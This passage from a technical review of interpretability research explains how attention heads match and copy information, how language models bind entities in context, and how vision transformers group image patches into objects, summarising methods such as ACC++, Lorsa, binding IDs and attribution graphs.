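score = σ₁(u₁ · x)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(u₂ · x)(v₂ · y) + …

This requires no labels, no special prompts and no training. But any matrix has an SVD, even a random one, so the directions u and v may not correspond to anything meaningful.

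*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* examines when this alignment occurs. Its toy model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features settled into ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head and trained it to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The head's matrix ended up with a single large singular value. Of the corresponding singular vectors, u pointed along the query feature and v along the key feature.

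The two features also became perpendicular to all the others. Singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another, so they can line up with several features only if those features are also perpendicular to one another. In a larger run with 100 features, the head had to match 20 pairs, and all 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors.

For a single pair, the paper proves that the singular vectors match the features exactly if the features spread evenly in all directions. Real features are not spread evenly, but when the toy features were about as uneven as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. A similarity of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees, so a singular vector may point only roughly along its feature. When a head has more features to match than dimensions, the least important features seem to share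 singular vectors.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the paper tests an indirect prediction. If singular vectors line up with features, and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then a few terms of the sum should account for the attention. The researchers subtracted the average score of the other positions from the score of the attended one and counted how many terms were needed to reach that difference. They did this for Pythia-160M, a small open model with saved copies from throughout its training, on a sentence where it had to supply a name. Four or fewer of the 64 terms were typically enough, and the number fell during training.

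The count makes the result look slightly better than it is, because it stops once the largest positive terms reach the total and ignores the negative terms. Still, the pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. Some of the largest contributions also came from terms with small singular values, so a few large singular values don't explain the result. The result shows that these directions are special for the head, but not what they represent.

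*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular vectors to trace how one head influences another. Its method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends from one token to another on a given prompt. It splits what each earlier head and MLP wrote at the two tokens into candidate signals along the head's singular vectors. It then removes candidates one at a time, starting with those estimated to matter most, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals, and the method then repeats the process on the heads that wrote them. Because ACC++ uses the attention weight after the softmax, it accounts for competition between positions, which QK attribution leaves out.

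On a name task in Gemma-2 2B, the resulting diagrams had on average 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the method's predecessor. A language model wrote a description of each signal, and a language-model judge checked whether the description was a better fit for the texts that most activated the signal than for random texts. This test is lenient, yet the share of signals that passed was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

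ACC++ can still reveal differences that a heatmap would miss. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". One head in GPT-2 Small copies the right name in such sentences. When that name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, as here, the head relies on more general signals about repeated structure. If these descriptions are right, the head uses different information to find the right name in each case, but Franco and colleagues consider the descriptions only suggestive. ACC++ also cannot trace what led an MLP to write a signal.

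### Replacing attention with sparser units

All of these methods treat each attention head as a unit to explain. This could be a mistake if a single function is spread over several heads that each also contribute to other functions, a possibility called attention superposition. The scores of any one head would then reflect only part of the reason for attending, mixed with reasons that belong to other functions.

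In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute, called Lorsa, for each attention layer. It takes the layer's input and is trained to reproduce its output. In Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads of a layer with about 6,000 small units, of which 64 are active at any token. Each unit copies a single number and writes it along a single direction.

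Many of the units have a narrow, recognisable function. Given "36+62=", Llama 3.1 8B's Lorsa uses three units to bring the first number to the end of the text. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. When He and colleagues had a language model describe Lorsa units and SAE features and then predict their behaviour from the descriptions, Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the rest.

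In one set of tests, the substitute left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, though this doesn't translate directly into a loss of accuracy in the model's predictions. More than half of the units stay inactive. The units also share their queries and keys in groups of 64, so Lorsa simplifies what a unit writes more than why it attends. Giving each unit its own smaller query and key made the results much worse.

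He and colleagues also estimated how many of the original heads contribute to each unit. They report in the main text that about a quarter of the units are spread over several heads, but their detailed count in an appendix gives about half, with a quarter drawing on two heads and another quarter on three or more.

Even the higher figure may not establish attention superposition. One of the units completes a phrase with "you" when the phrase has occurred before, and it draws almost equally on two original heads. Both are induction heads, so each may perform the whole function by itself. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count as an example a function that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are examined together. They also point out that a unit that writes along one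 direction has to split a general behaviour such as copying into many pieces. Lorsa does contain separate units for copying "you", last names and abbreviations.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* changes the model itself by adding a gate to every connection between two positions. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the match between query and key, and a closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. Further training closes as many gates as possible while holding the model's prediction error near a target.

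GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, or fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%. The paper describes this as preserving performance, but the target errors were slightly higher than the original ones, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. With these increases, the probability the models give to the correct next token is typically about 2% and 4% lower, respectively. OLMo mostly kept its scores on a range of benchmarks.

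The sparse model is much easier to read. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when copying a letter sequence took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across several other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections. Computing which connections carry the influence of one feature on another took minutes instead of hours. But these results explain the retrained model, which may do the task differently from the original, so the method is more convincing as a way to build readable models than to read existing ones.

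### Describing a head over many texts

HeadVis instead shows how an unmodified head behaves on a wide range of text. In the earlier example, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". HeadVis shows that only the matching is unusual, since the OV circuit copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Luger and colleagues found other heads that extend induction this way, matching words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. Heads in early layers more often require an exact token match.

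A head's role in one task is usually a poor predictor of what it does elsewhere. Multiple-choice questions, for example, make up a tiny part of a model's training text, so training is unlikely to produce a head that handles only them. A head can also have several unrelated functions. The head that links the digits of a year also measures the width of a line of text, which is the function researchers identified first. HeadVis showed that it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning.

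For this head, the queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours. Those of the answer-selecting head from the multiple-choice example form one continuous cloud, which fits the guess that it has a single general role. Luger and colleagues add that a head can do several jobs without superposition, because it can write in many directions and later layers can distinguish its outputs. A neuron with several jobs would still write along one direction, so other neurons would have to resolve the ambiguity.

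Narrow tests can find a real mechanism in a head and still give a false impression of what the head does in general. For example, one head attends to the foreign city in a list, and the mechanism shows up clearly in its vectors. After subtracting the averages, Luger and colleagues found a cosine similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and of about 0 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its cities are mildly similar, at 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the relation. Yet on ordinary text, some of the examples that activate this head most do not involve places.

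Examples of text that activates a head don't show what would have stopped it from activating. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* tries to describe both, using rules about pairs of features. For example, a skip-gram rule might be that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", and an absence rule might be that "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses "English". In a counting rule, the result depends on which pattern occurs more often.

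Researchers trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and tested whether skip-gram rules could predict when its features were active. One feature in the first layer needed little more than the rule "If … then". About 100 rules described most features well, but predictions in later layers were worse and needed more rules.

Absence rules bear on how often heads prefer one kind of token and fall back on another, a question that QK attribution left open. To find candidates, the researchers looked for a distractor, a key feature that attracts more attention than the one in the skip-gram rule and suppresses the output. In different places, the paper gives the share of features with a distractor as over a quarter, over a third and a majority. A distractor is fairly easy to find in the weights because there are thousands of features to search. The output feature's lower activity on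 texts that contained the distractor is more informative, although only a small share of the texts contained it.

### Where the methods agree and conflict

The methods differ in how much they ask of the researcher and in what has to be true for their results to hold.

| Method | Needs | Assumes | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | Prompts with matching and non-matching keys | The keys differ only in the chosen property | The directions that encode this property |
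| ACC++ | The model's weights and one run on a prompt | Singular vectors line up with features | The signals behind an attention weight and their origin |
| Lorsa | A trained substitute for each layer | Each function writes along one direction | Thousands of narrow units |
| Sparse post-training | Further training of the whole model | The new model works like the old one, if the aim is to explain the old one | A model with few connections |
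| HeadVis | Many texts, a feature dictionary and a person's judgement | The examples viewed are representative | Hypotheses about a head's general behaviour |
| Rule extraction | SAEs for a head's input and output | Pairs of features capture what matters | Rules that predict a feature's activity |

Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with several methods that replace a component's activity and observe the effect on the output. The diagrams largely overlapped, so the methods agree reasonably well on which heads matter. The comparison didn't test whether they would also agree on what a head matches.

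The results of these methods appear to conflict on how many dimensions a match involves. Most ACC++ signals lie along a single singular vector, Lee and colleagues needed nine or ten dimensions for the word in the box task, and Lorsa performed badly with fewer than the original 64. These figures come from different heads and models, but the scope of each method probably explains much of the difference. ACC++ describes one prompt at a time. A head that can match "jam", "hat" and many other words needs several dimensions overall, even if a question about jam uses only one of them. Lorsa's units have to work on every text, so they need enough dimensions for all the comparisons the original head can make.

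For a more direct comparison, Luger and colleagues propose applying methods such as Lorsa to a few early heads that HeadVis has already made understandable. They expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three units and keep the answer-selecting head as one.

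## How models keep track of particular people and objects

Knowing what an attention head matches on does not explain how a model records which facts belong together. Suppose that in a story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. A readout at the end of the story might list "Bob", "Carla", "bottle", "cup", "beer" and "coffee". The list could be the same if Bob had poured the coffee and Carla the beer. To answer a question about Carla's cup, the model needs to represent which drink goes with which person and container. This is called binding, and the question of how a network does it is called the binding problem.

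The story is new, so the model can't have learned these facts in training. The bindings must be somewhere in the vectors it computes while reading.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the vectors of things that belong together. In their main task, the text might state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. The vectors at the two countries would then be

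vector at "France" = f(France) + b(1)

vector at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(2)

where f represents the country and b is the tag. The vectors at "Alice" and "Bob" contain corresponding tags for people. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag has the same number as his.

If this is right, changing the country without changing its tag should be possible. Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA 30B on two texts and replaced the vectors at one country in the first text with the vectors at a country in the second. The model then linked the new country to the person who had lived in the old one, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. They also changed the position encodings so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to have swapped places in the text. This hardly affected the answers, so the model was not just pairing each person with the nearest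 country.

For a more direct test, they swapped only the tags. They averaged over 500 samples to get the difference between the second tag and the first, Δ = b(2) − b(1). Adding Δ to the vector at "France" gives f(France) + b(2), and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" gives f(Thailand) + b(1). The model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often it still gave the answer correct for the original text.

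| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because two changes that each ruin the answers cancel out when combined, which would be very unlikely if they were just damaging the vectors. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The accuracy measure is somewhat lenient, since it compares only the answers available in the text and corrects for the model's general preference for some of them.

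The tags also seem to be fairly general. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit and 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 for tags from the same task. With tags from short biographies, it was only 0.47, though still above the 0.31 for random vectors. Swapping tags worked better in larger models of both families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia. But they also found a question-answering task where the model binds by a method other than binding IDs.

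### Looking up Carla's drink

Binding IDs explain how the vectors record who has what, but not how the model finds the right drink when asked a question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories like the one about Bob and Carla. In their account, the tags are ordering IDs, which mark each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.

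The central step is called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later. The copy at the later token, the pointer, contributes to an attention head's query. When the pointer matches the address in the head's key, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the useful information from it. Because the question comes after the story, the model can't use it to select information while processing the story, so it makes sense to label information first and retrieve it when a question requires it.

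When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the process runs as follows.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" contain the tags "second person" and "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" contains copies of both tags. It also contains a tag of its own, "second drink".
3. By layer 34, the tags for Carla and the cup have also reached the last token of the prompt, a colon. They match the copies at "coffee", and attention heads bring back the tag "second drink".
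4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token represents "second drink". Between layers 52 and 56, this tag matches the one at "coffee", and heads copy the drink itself. The model answers "coffee".

The model looks back at the same word twice, first for its place in the order and then for its meaning. Between the two lookbacks, the model has already selected the drink, but the last token doesn't yet represent coffee. A readout that lists words could easily miss that selection.

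To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the people and containers in reverse order and two new drinks. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the vector at the final colon from the run on this story into the run on the original. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the model instead answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. This is the expected result if the vector there means "first drink".

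In another experiment, the team swapped the vectors at the two people and the two containers. If the model recomputes everything that follows, the tags at the drinks and at the question both change, so they still match and the answer stays the same. When the team kept the vectors at the drinks fixed, the tags no longer matched and the model named the other drink. It is hard to see how a looser account, such as a general association between Carla and coffee, would predict both results.

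The experiments used only simple, templated stories where the model answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds on easy cases but don't explain its mistakes. They are also weaker evidence about beliefs than the paper's title suggests, because neither person in these stories sees what the other does. Retrieving what Carla believes about her own cup is therefore no different from retrieving what the cup contains.

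Another set of stories states whether one person can see the other. If Bob can see Carla, the right answer about his belief is "coffee" rather than "unknown". The team took vectors from a story where he could see her and put them into one where he couldn't. Replacing the vectors at the sentence about visibility changed the answer when done in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced. This would be expected if a pointer at the question has to match an address at the visibility sentence. The attention heads may then copy Carla's ordering ID, but stories with only two people aren't enough to tell.

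### Longer lists of people

Tags for "first" and "second" work well in a story with two people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested stories with 20 people and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. The positional mechanism goes to a certain place in the list, such as the second person. The lexical mechanism takes the name given in the question and finds the item that appeared next to it in the story. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer's own token.

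All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts in which their answers would differ. In the first text of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the model's run on the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

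| What the vector contains | Predicted answer on the first text |
|---|---|
| "Second person in the list" | Jam, because Joe is second |
| "Ann" | Ale, because Ann loves ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea, the original answer |

In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the start or end of a list of 20. For positions in the middle, it explained only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were near misses, such as an item belonging to someone one or two places away. The tags for middle positions therefore seem imprecise. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that a model confuses two binding IDs when their vectors are close together.

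Word order determines which of the other two mechanisms helps. In "Tim loves tea", a head at "tea" can copy information from "Tim", so when asked about Tim, the model can find "tea" through his name. But a head at "Tim" can't copy anything from "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to use "tea" to find a pointer to Tim, and then follow it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive "pointer" is just the answer itself by repeating the transfer with an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the first text. If the vector had contained the word, the model would have output "cod", but it did not. When they made the same transfer one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did output "cod".

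To see how far the three mechanisms account for the model's behaviour, they wrote a formula that gives each item i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos × bell curve around position P + w_lex (if i is the lexical answer) + w_ref (if i is the reflexive answer)

The width of the bell curve depends on P, and the weights come from fitting the formula to the model's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average. Predicting a single item from position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 from treating all items as equally likely. This comparison overstates the need for three mechanisms, because a position-only formula that allows for the blur scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The 0.95 score also measures agreement with averages over 150 interventions, not with individual answers.

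The same general pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method, contrastive covariance, which separated order from the word itself in the box task. "Position" here means a place in the list, so these results are consistent with the earlier experiments on binding IDs, in which moving people around had little effect. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position encodings after the vectors at the names and countries already contained the tags.

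### Choosing between two names

The name task that Franco and colleagues used, called indirect object identification, requires a similar distinction. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the second of the two names. Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 Small performs this task. Some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated. Others move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes a third group attend less to "John" and so copy "Mary". Part of the information concerned the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues could not tell which aspect of the position the model represented.

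A later team investigated this with SAEs trained on the outputs of the model's attention layers. Of the hundreds of features active at the second "John" in layer 5, only three had a substantial effect on the model's answer when the team removed them one at a time. All three respond to repeated words. Two mattered when the first "John" came before "and", as it does here, and one when it came after, as in "Mary and John". This suggested that the model just tracks which side of "and" the repeated name was on, rather than counting words or names.

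The team then tested this without the SAEs. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from a sentence that had other names and extra text before and between them, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its preference for the right name, where 0% is the preference that remained when the outputs were set to zero. When the replacement outputs came from the original sentence with only "and" changed to "alongside", the model kept about 43%. The word "and" therefore matters much more than the distance, although 43% is too high for it to be the whole explanation.

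The same features also show how the model uses this information. If "John" came after "and", the features lower a later head's attention score for the name after "and", which is the wrong one. If "John" came before "and", they raise the score for the name after "and", which in this case is the right one. Wang and colleagues described only the first effect. The second agrees well with the "second item in a parallel pair" signal that Franco and colleagues found.

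Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in these attention scores across 100 prompts. But the SAEs did not explain the entire process. Replacing the attention outputs with their SAE reconstructions did little harm in layers 1 to 6, but in layers 0, 7 and 8 it noticeably weakened the model's preference for the right name.

### Features that apply to many people

Other features describe a person without identifying them. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found features that indicate whether the model can recall facts about someone or something. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then searched the SAE features at the last token of each name for ones that separated known from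 unknown entities in all four categories.

The best feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the best one for unknown entities was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Features that worked across categories were most common in the middle layers. The labels are imperfect because a model can produce a correct fact by chance about a player it has never encountered. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown entities were active more often on these songs.

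These features also affect what the model says. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Permanently removing this feature's direction from the model made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the model may not normally use the features in quite this way, though random features added at the same strength provided a comparison. Strengthening the entity features had similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

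In a sentence about Michael Jordan and Wilson Brown, both features could be active, each at a different name. Their positions show which of the two men the model can recall facts about. But once an attention head copies "unknown" to a later token, something else has to record which man it refers to.

Emotions raise the same problem. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of broad emotion concepts. If the direction for fear is the same whoever is afraid, finding it active in a scene with Bob and Carla shows that fear is in focus, but not which of them is afraid. An ordering ID or a similar tag could link the fear to one of them. But the binding experiments described here concern drinks, countries and similar items, so a separate test would be needed to show that models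 bind emotions to people in the same way.

### Parts of the same object in an image

The binding problem arises at an earlier stage in vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. A car may cover dozens of patches, so before the model can represent which car is red, it has to represent which patches belong to the same car.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to take the vectors of two patches, x and y, and decide whether they came from the same object. Their best probe has the form

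p = sigmoid(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and the sigmoid turns the result into a probability. This is very similar to an attention score. A linear probe, which adds up a separate score for each patch, can't do the job properly. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for every patch of one car and −1 for every patch of another. Two patches of the same car add up to 2 or −2, and patches of different cars add up to 0, which lies in between. Multiplying the numbers gives 1 for any pair from the same car and −1 for a mixed pair.

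Always answering "different objects" would be right 72.6% of the time on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. The probe's accuracy depended on how the vision model had been trained.

| Model | How it learned | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of the same image | 90.2% |
| Supervised model | Naming the main object in an image | 84.2% |
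| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in missing patches | 76.3% |

The low result for MAE shows that the transformer design alone doesn't make a model represent objects this way. In DINOv2, the probe could distinguish overlapping deer and link separate visible parts of the same deer.

Li and colleagues also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it separated the individual cars. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together as one object. This is only one picture, but it suggests that a model can represent which car a patch belongs to and then lose much of that information.

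The model may use the binding information while it is present. In the middle layers, patches of the same object attended to each other somewhat more, but the correlation was weak, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two layers shown. In another experiment, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each vector that the probe reads among the patches, and a standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. Giving all patches of an object the same average signal instead raised the score from 35.1 to 37.0. These changes suggest that the information is useful, but they don't claim to have shown that binding causes better performance. They also assume that the probe cleanly separates binding from everything else in the vector.

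The high accuracy may give too favourable an impression, because two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used a similar probe to measure how the result changes with distance. For pairs from the same object, the probability that the probe gave was roughly

P(same object) = a × exp(−d / λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ determines how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The probe had learned from equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a value below 0.5 means that it leaned towards the wrong answer. Its accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% for those covering 64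 or more.

Singal points out that some decline is expected, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The size of the decline also varied a good deal between types of probe. The mistakes with objects of the same class are more informative. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than objects of different classes. Comparing the vectors' overall similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Part of what looks like a representation of one particular car therefore seems to represent cars in general, which fits the picture of the three red cars.

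SAEs can show which properties a vision model combines to recognise an object. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues inspected 6,600 features by hand and traced how features in one layer influence those in the next. For a photo of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features up to layer 5 responded to green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, and features for round fruit appeared in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smith apples combined colour and shape. Other features responded to positions in the image, and some of these contributed to a feature for the left side of an object.

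The method can also reveal when a model relies on the wrong object. For a photo of a freight car, the features behind the model's answer included a container, a wheel and graffiti. The researchers found misleading features, such as the graffiti, in seven classes and removed them. The model then got better at telling real examples of a class from images with only the misleading object. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

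These diagrams explain much of each model's behaviour, with average scores from 82% to 94%. But to keep the diagrams small enough to read, Kim and colleagues average each feature over all patches and leave out the attention heads. For a picture of a green apple beside a red ball, the diagram could contain "green", "red" and "round" without showing which object was green.

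## What attending changes in the representation, and why it is hard to trace

In the story about Bob and Carla, attention heads at "coffee" copied Carla's tag to that position, and the vectors at "Carla" did not change. In a model that generates text from left to right, a head adds its output only at the position that attends, so a later token cannot change the vectors at earlier ones. When a token attends to a person's name, the head copies part of what the model represents about that person to the token's position, so the representation of the person spreads over many positions and layers.

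### Following one fact about Alice

Suppose a text begins "Alice is a surgeon. She has to be at the", and the model continues it with "hospital". The vector at "Alice" cannot represent her occupation at any layer, because the word "surgeon" comes later. Information about her occupation could reach the end of the text in three steps.

1. In layer 5, a head at "surgeon" attends to "Alice" and copies her name and gender.
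2. In layer 12, a head at "She" attends to "surgeon", because the copied gender matches the pronoun, and copies the occupation.
3. In layer 20, a head at "the" attends to "She" and copies the occupation again, which makes "hospital" likely.

This example is invented, but in the Aunt Sally text, too, one head copies information that helps a later head find the right token.

No single vector now contains everything the text has said about Alice. The vector at "surgeon" contains her name and occupation, while the one at "the" may contain only the occupation. The contents also depend on the layer, so a readout at "She" would detect "surgeon" in layer 15 but not in layer 10. Removing "surgeon" from its own position in layer 15 would be too late, because the vector at "She" would already contain a copy.

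The OV circuit determines what each copy contains. At position t, a head writes

write(t) = Σₛ A(t, s) W_O W_V xₛ

where A(t, s) is the attention weight from t to s, xₛ is the residual stream vector at s, W_V produces the value, and W_O turns the result back into a residual stream vector. The product W_O W_V is the same for every text.

Suppose the "surgeon" feature has an activity of 2 at its own position. In step 2, the head's weight is 0.6 and its OV circuit passes the feature on at half strength, so the feature arrives at "She" with an activity of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the head in step 3 has a weight of 0.5 and passes on 80%, it adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24 at "the". Another head at "the" might attend directly to "surgeon" with a weight of 0.2 and pass on half, adding 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. A readout at "the" would show the total of 0.44 but not the two routes.

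Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributed to a link between two features in neighbouring layers. They call this amount the head loading:

head loading = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) × A_h(t, s)

Here vₛ and aₛ are the direction and activity of the source feature at position s, vₜ and aₜ are those of the target feature at position t, and V_h and O_h are the value and output matrices of head h. The bracketed part measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The full link also includes a part that passes through the MLP and a part that the residual stream carries unchanged.

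Suppose the source activity is 2, the target activity is 0.6, and one head has a weight of 0.6 and a bracketed term of 0.5. Its loading is 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.36. A second head with a weight of 0.9 but a bracketed term of only 0.05 has a loading of about 0.05, even though it would look more important on a heatmap of the weights.

### What attention layers write

Head loadings show which heads carried a feature on one prompt. To find out what attention layers write in general, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) trained SAEs only on the outputs of attention layers. The same team traced GPT-2 Small's choice between two names to the word "and".

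They concatenated the outputs of all heads in a layer, just before the model combines them, and trained one SAE on the resulting vector. Each feature's direction therefore has a separate segment for every head. A segment's length divided by the sum of all the segments' lengths estimates that head's share in writing the feature. If a feature's segments have lengths of 3 and 1 for two heads and 0 for the rest, the first head's share is 75%.

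Three families of features appeared in every model studied. Induction features predict a particular next token because it followed the current token earlier. For example, one predicts "board" after "black" if "blackboard" has already occurred. Local features represent things like whether the current sentence is a question. Broader features represent things like whether the text is about pets. All three families depend on information from earlier tokens, as expected of an attention layer.

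In GPT-2 Small, the SAEs used between 3 and 21 active features on average, depending on the layer. The team sampled 30 features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable. When they replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 76 to 99% of the benefit it gets from that layer. This scale is generous, because 0% means setting the whole output to zero.

Kissane and colleagues then looked at the ten features with the largest share for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They therefore estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. They say "at least" because a head whose top ten features are related could still have other roles.

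The true figure could also be lower, since the researchers judged by eye which features were related and may have missed some connections. For example, the answer-selecting head in Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to have one general behaviour, even though its features differed completely between tasks.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed, without using an SAE, that one head in layer 10 has two roles. It copies digits from earlier in a text and helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. Of the 12 heads in that layer, removing this one did the most damage on both tasks. So even when a head loading correctly identifies a head, it doesn't show which role the head was playing.

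### What frozen attention weights leave out

The standard attribution graph deliberately leaves out part of what causes a model's output. *Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 Anthropic paper that introduced these graphs, replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features. In a cross-layer transcoder, those features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

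Researchers then freeze the attention weights, treating them as constants, in a procedure that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. They also freeze the numbers that rescale the residual stream and add prompt-specific error terms to correct for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The OV circuits stay in place. The model then has no nonlinear step between features, so one feature's effect on another is a sum of products, like the 0.24 and 0.2 in the Alice example.

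However, this leaves out step 1. The head at "surgeon" copied Alice's gender, which raised the attention weight from "She" to "surgeon" in step 2. If the weight would have been 0.1 without the copy, the copy raised the occupation's activity at "She" from 0.1 to 0.6. A frozen graph treats the 0.6 weight as given and attributes none of this increase to "Alice". It would show a path from "surgeon" to "hospital" but not why the model linked the surgeon to "She".

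A change in an earlier vector can affect a head's output by changing what the head copies or by changing its attention weights. Freezing the attention weights preserves only the first effect. Kamath and colleagues report that this makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts. QK attribution can explain the weights, but only once a researcher knows which heads to examine.

### Counting the routes

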